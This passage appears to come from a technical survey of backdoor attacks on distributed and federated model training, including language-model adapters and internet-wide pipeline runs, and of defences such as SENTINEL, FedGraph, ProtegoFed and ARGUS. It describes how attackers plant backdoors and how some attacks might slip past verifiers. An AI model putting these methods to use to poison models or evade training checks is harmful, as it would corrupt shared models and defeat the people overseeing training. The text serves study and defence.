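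The experiment doesn't show why the gradual version lasted longer. A sudden change may disrupt the model so much that training in the other stages counteracts it, while small changes prompt little correction. The backdoor may also have lasted longer because the gradual attack finished later and left less ordinary training to weaken it. The safety training used a learning rate only a tenth of that used for fine-tuning, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

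The evidence comes from one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also needs the original model, but this is a less serious limitation because anyone can get a public model. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which layers it will hold, since it could prepare a separate difference for every possible stage.

A more important limit is that only one machine held each stage. Larger systems have several machines train copies of the same stage and average their weights. If eight machines held the second stage and one was malicious, averaging would shrink its additions to an eighth of their size, and the server could compare the eight versions. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

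They also did not test any defence during training. The duplicate computation that Lu and colleagues proposed might detect the attack if the checking machine honestly trains its own copy of the suspect's layers, because the attacker's additions would then make the two sets of outputs differ. If the checking machine instead copies its weights from the suspect, it would copy the backdoor too.

### SENTINEL: checking what passes between stages

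Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, proposed a cheaper check in March 2026. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that trains language models on other people's computers. Their system has several workers at each stage and routes all activations and gradients through trusted machines called verifiers, which don't repeat the computation. Instead, each verifier keeps a running average of the activations at its point in the pipeline:

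$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_{t,r}$$

Here $h_{t,r}$ holds the activations from worker $r$ at step $t$, $d$ is the number of workers at that stage, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how slowly the average changes. For example, if $\beta=0.9$ and the old average for one activation is 10, a current average of 12 across the workers raises it to 10.2. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients.

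The verifier compares what each worker sends with the running average from the previous step, using four measures, such as the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a worker whose deviation is unusual compared with recent deviations by honest workers, and bans workers that it flags repeatedly. If a worker early in the pipeline sends bad activations, later verifiers are notified, so they don't flag the honest workers that processed them.

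In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million weights, eight workers at each of 16 stages. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. The table gives the model's error at the end of training, which was 3.82 without an attack.

| What malicious workers sent | Share caught | Error without SENTINEL | Error with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
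| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 10% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the most damaging attacks but missed some that did little harm. In a test with a four-billion-weight model and 176 workers, it caught 69% of malicious workers, and the final error was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

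Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their defense against attempts to disrupt training, and they list backdoors among the threats that remain. They prove that workers who stay below the detection threshold can move the result only a limited distance from a good solution. Like the theorems about outlier-resistant averaging, this proof does not rule out a backdoor, because a model with low error can still contain one.

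The attack by Ersoy and colleagues might well pass SENTINEL's checks. It mainly changes what the model does when the trigger is present, and the other participants' training data presumably doesn't contain the trigger, so the activations that verifiers see may hardly change. SENTINEL did catch an attacker who knew about the running average and tried to move gradually away from it, but that attacker was trying to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor.

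The method also needs a period of honest training at the start, trustworthy first and last stages, and an honest majority at every stage. Assigning workers to stages at random makes such majorities more likely. If $p$ stages have $d$ workers each, all of them have an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ as long as the number of malicious workers is at most

$$p\left(\frac d2-\sqrt{\frac d2\,\ln\frac p\epsilon}\right)$$

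For 16 stages with 100 workers each and 99% certainty, the formula allows 492 malicious workers out of 1,600. With eight workers per stage, as in the main tests, the result is negative, so the formula provides no guarantee.

### Training runs over the open internet

Companies have used pipelines to train models with outside contributors. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three of the company's runs: Node0-7.5B in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and Pluralis-13B in September 2026. The names give the approximate number of weights in billions. Pluralis says the first run used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. The 8B run was the longest, with 532 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text.

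In the company's current system, described in *Agora* (2026), a central program called the Authorizer admits each machine and assigns it to a stage that needs more capacity. The machines then check each other's authorisation without contacting the Authorizer every time. This keeps out strangers and stops an attacker from freely choosing its stage. However, the Authorizer can assign more powerful machines to more demanding stages, so an attacker might influence its assignment through the hardware it offers. The checks only verify identity, so they would not stop an admitted machine from adding a backdoor to its own weights.

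SENTINEL would fit the older Pluralis design better than the newer one. SENTINEL's verifiers run on "trainers", central machines that pass activations between stages. In the 13B run, Pluralis replaced this routing with direct exchanges between participants. Using SENTINEL there would require other trusted machines between the stages, or some way to trust the participants' own checks.

A snapshot of the dashboard for the 8B run shows Pluralis itself operating 92% of the computing power, with outsiders contributing the rest. Unlike in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, machines at the same stage also averaged some of their weights during that run, which should dilute a lone attacker's changes.

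Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* on an early training run of a larger model, with 100 billion weights, in a pipeline of 16 stages on single graphics cards in different parts of the world. If the stages are about equal in size, each holds roughly six billion weights, several times as many as the whole model that Ersoy and colleagues attacked.

So far these projects are small next to the training of leading models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that the largest models from Pluralis and two similar projects used about a thousandth of the computing power.

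### Sharing only fragments of a model

In fragment sharing, each participant trains and exchanges only a fraction of the weights. *Backdoor Attack to Giant Model in Fragment-Sharing Federated Learning* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents two attacks for this setting. In one, a malicious participant fine-tunes the model so that a single fragment carries the backdoor, then shares that fragment. In the other, several attackers each share a fragment containing part of the backdoor, and the backdoor is complete when an honest participant has received all the fragments.

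A defender who inspects fragments separately could miss the version of the attack with several attackers. Zhuang and colleagues had similarly found that some backdoor-critical layers carry a backdoor only in combination. The fragment attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time after about 20 rounds. Although the paper's title includes the word "giant", the test model was ResNet-34, an image network with about 21 million weights, so the result may not apply to models too large for one participant to train.

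### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank may know its customers' incomes and whether they repaid their loans, while a shop knows what they bought. The shop runs its sub-network on the purchases and sends the output to the bank. The bank combines this with the output of its own sub-network, predicts who will repay, and sends back a gradient for each customer, which the shop uses to update its sub-network.

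A dishonest shop doesn't have the labels (here, the repayment records), so it can't mislabel its data. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021), Liu, Zou and colleagues showed that it can still insert a backdoor if it can identify a few people in the target class. Suppose the shop knows that Ann repaid her loan. For customers with a certain unusual purchase, it replaces the gradients from the bank with Ann's. Its sub-network then learns to treat that purchase as a sign that the customer will repay. Encrypting the gradients doesn't prevent this, because the shop can copy Ann's encrypted gradient without reading it.

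The bank can defend against this by disguising the labels during training. It turns each label into a mixture of several classes, trains the model to predict the mixtures, and keeps the decoder that converts them back. The gradient for one known customer then points less clearly to one class. Liu and colleagues report that this blocked the attack and reduced accuracy less than existing defences did.

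Unlike participants in ordinary federated learning, the shop can also send false outputs after training has ended, because it usually has to run its sub-network for every new prediction. Defenses therefore have to protect predictions as well as training.

### Adapters on a frozen language model

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together often leave its original weights unchanged and train only an adapter. In the most common type, the model adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix $W$:

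$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights, while a $B$ with four columns and an $A$ with four rows contain 8,000 in total. Participants send only $B$ and $A$ to the server.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in adapters for three models with about seven billion weights each. The adapter for one of them, Llama 2, had 16.8 million weights, or 0.25% of the total. Each round had ten participants, up to four of whom trained on poisoned text. In one set of tests, the attackers wanted the model to give negative answers whenever the trigger appeared. With Llama 2 and plain averaging, five attacks succeeded between 44% and 92% of the time, so restricting every participant to 0.25% of the weights didn't prevent backdoors.

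Their defence relies on attackers agreeing with each other more than honest participants do, since the attackers all train for the same hidden goal:

1. The server measures the cosine similarity between every two updates and links participants whose updates are very similar.
2. It describes each participant by its place in this network: how many links it has, how often it connects others, and how close it is to the rest.
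3. It groups participants by these descriptions, keeps the majority group and discards the outliers.

Suppose four of ten participants are attackers. The similarity is 0.9 between any two attackers and 0.5 between every other pair, and the server links pairs with a similarity above 0.8. Each attacker then has three links and each honest participant has none, so the attackers stand out.

In the tests of negative answers on Llama 2, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. None of the five backdoors worked. FLAME, which treats close agreement as a sign of honesty, caught about 19% of malicious updates and rejected half of the honest ones. On the most uneven data, FedGraph's detection rate fell to about 85%.

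The other results are less clear. According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success below 10%, but one backdoor meant to make Llama 2 answer forbidden questions still worked 21% of the time, and two that made it refuse ordinary requests worked 15% and 18% of the time. The attacks aimed at forbidden questions also weren't really backdoors, because under plain averaging Llama 2 answered about 47% of those questions with the trigger and 44% without it. The poisoned data had mostly weakened its safety training in general.

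The evidence that FedGraph preserves ordinary language ability is weak. The fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging. Both are far worse than expected from a working model this size.

A lone attacker should also be hard for FedGraph to catch, because no other attacker is sending similar updates. Several attackers could try to make their updates less alike, as colluding attackers have done against other defences.

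### Poisoned text in honest participants' data

An attacker may not need to control any participant. Companies collect training text from users and public sources, so one person could place poisoned examples in the data of many honest organisations. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *ProtegoFed*. A backdoor began to appear when about 2% of everyone's examples were poisoned and was strong at 10%.

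Comparing updates hardly helps here, because every participant's update carries the same backdoor. In a test on questions from the web, with an inserted word as the trigger, the backdoor worked 98% of the time without a defence and 97% of the time with either Krum or the median. ProtegoFed searches the data instead, before training begins:

1. Each participant calculates how every one of its examples would change one part of the adapter, and groups examples with similar effects. To make the difference clearer, it first converts the changes into frequencies, as one can do with a sound. A backdoor links many different inputs to the same output, which shows up mostly in the low frequencies.
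2. It sends the server the average of its largest group.
3. The server groups these averages, takes the centre of the largest group, and sends it to everyone as a reference for clean data.
4. Each participant groups its examples again with this reference included, and keeps only those in the same group as the reference.

The reference helps organisations whose data are mostly poisoned, which would otherwise mistake their largest group of examples for the clean one. In the main tests, 25 participants each had 10% poisoned data. ProtegoFed reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four kinds of trigger, and found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples. In its worst case, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean, but accuracy on the main task stayed about the same.

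The method assumes that all participants are honest, because a malicious one could skip the filtering. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest combining the method with a defence that inspects updates.

### Training without a server

Some groups train without a server. Each participant, or node, holds the whole model, exchanges it with only a few neighbours, and averages what it receives. An attacker sends its model only to its own neighbours, but they pass the backdoor on to theirs. No honest node receives enough updates to judge reliably what is normal.

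Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, proposed a defence called ARGUS in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. Each node tests the models it receives by searching for a small pattern that makes the model assign many images to one class.
2. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model.
3. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar pattern, and eventually cuts off a neighbour whose models it keeps rejecting.

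A node needs to check with its neighbours because uneven data cause false alarms. A node with many pictures of birds sends a model that leans towards "bird", and another node may flag this as a backdoor. In a false alarm, different nodes find different, random-looking patterns, whereas a real trigger tends to produce similar ones.

In the main tests, two of 16 nodes were malicious and each node had three neighbours. The attackers knew about the defence and sent random patterns in response to other nodes' requests. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 photographs, the backdoor's success rate was 72.4% without a defence, 15.1% with Multi-Krum and 1.7% with ARGUS. Accuracy was 53.3% with ARGUS and 54.7% with an ideal defence that was given the attackers' identities. On more uneven data, nodes that judged models without consulting other nodes rejected over 80% of the models they received, and accuracy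 was 13 percentage points lower than with the ideal defence.

ARGUS requires each node to have enough honest neighbours to confirm an alarm. It looks only for small patterns added to an image, so it doesn't cover triggers like the green cars of 2018, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. ARGUS would be hard to adapt to a pipeline, because a node needs the whole model to search for a trigger, and the holder of one stage can't run the others alone.
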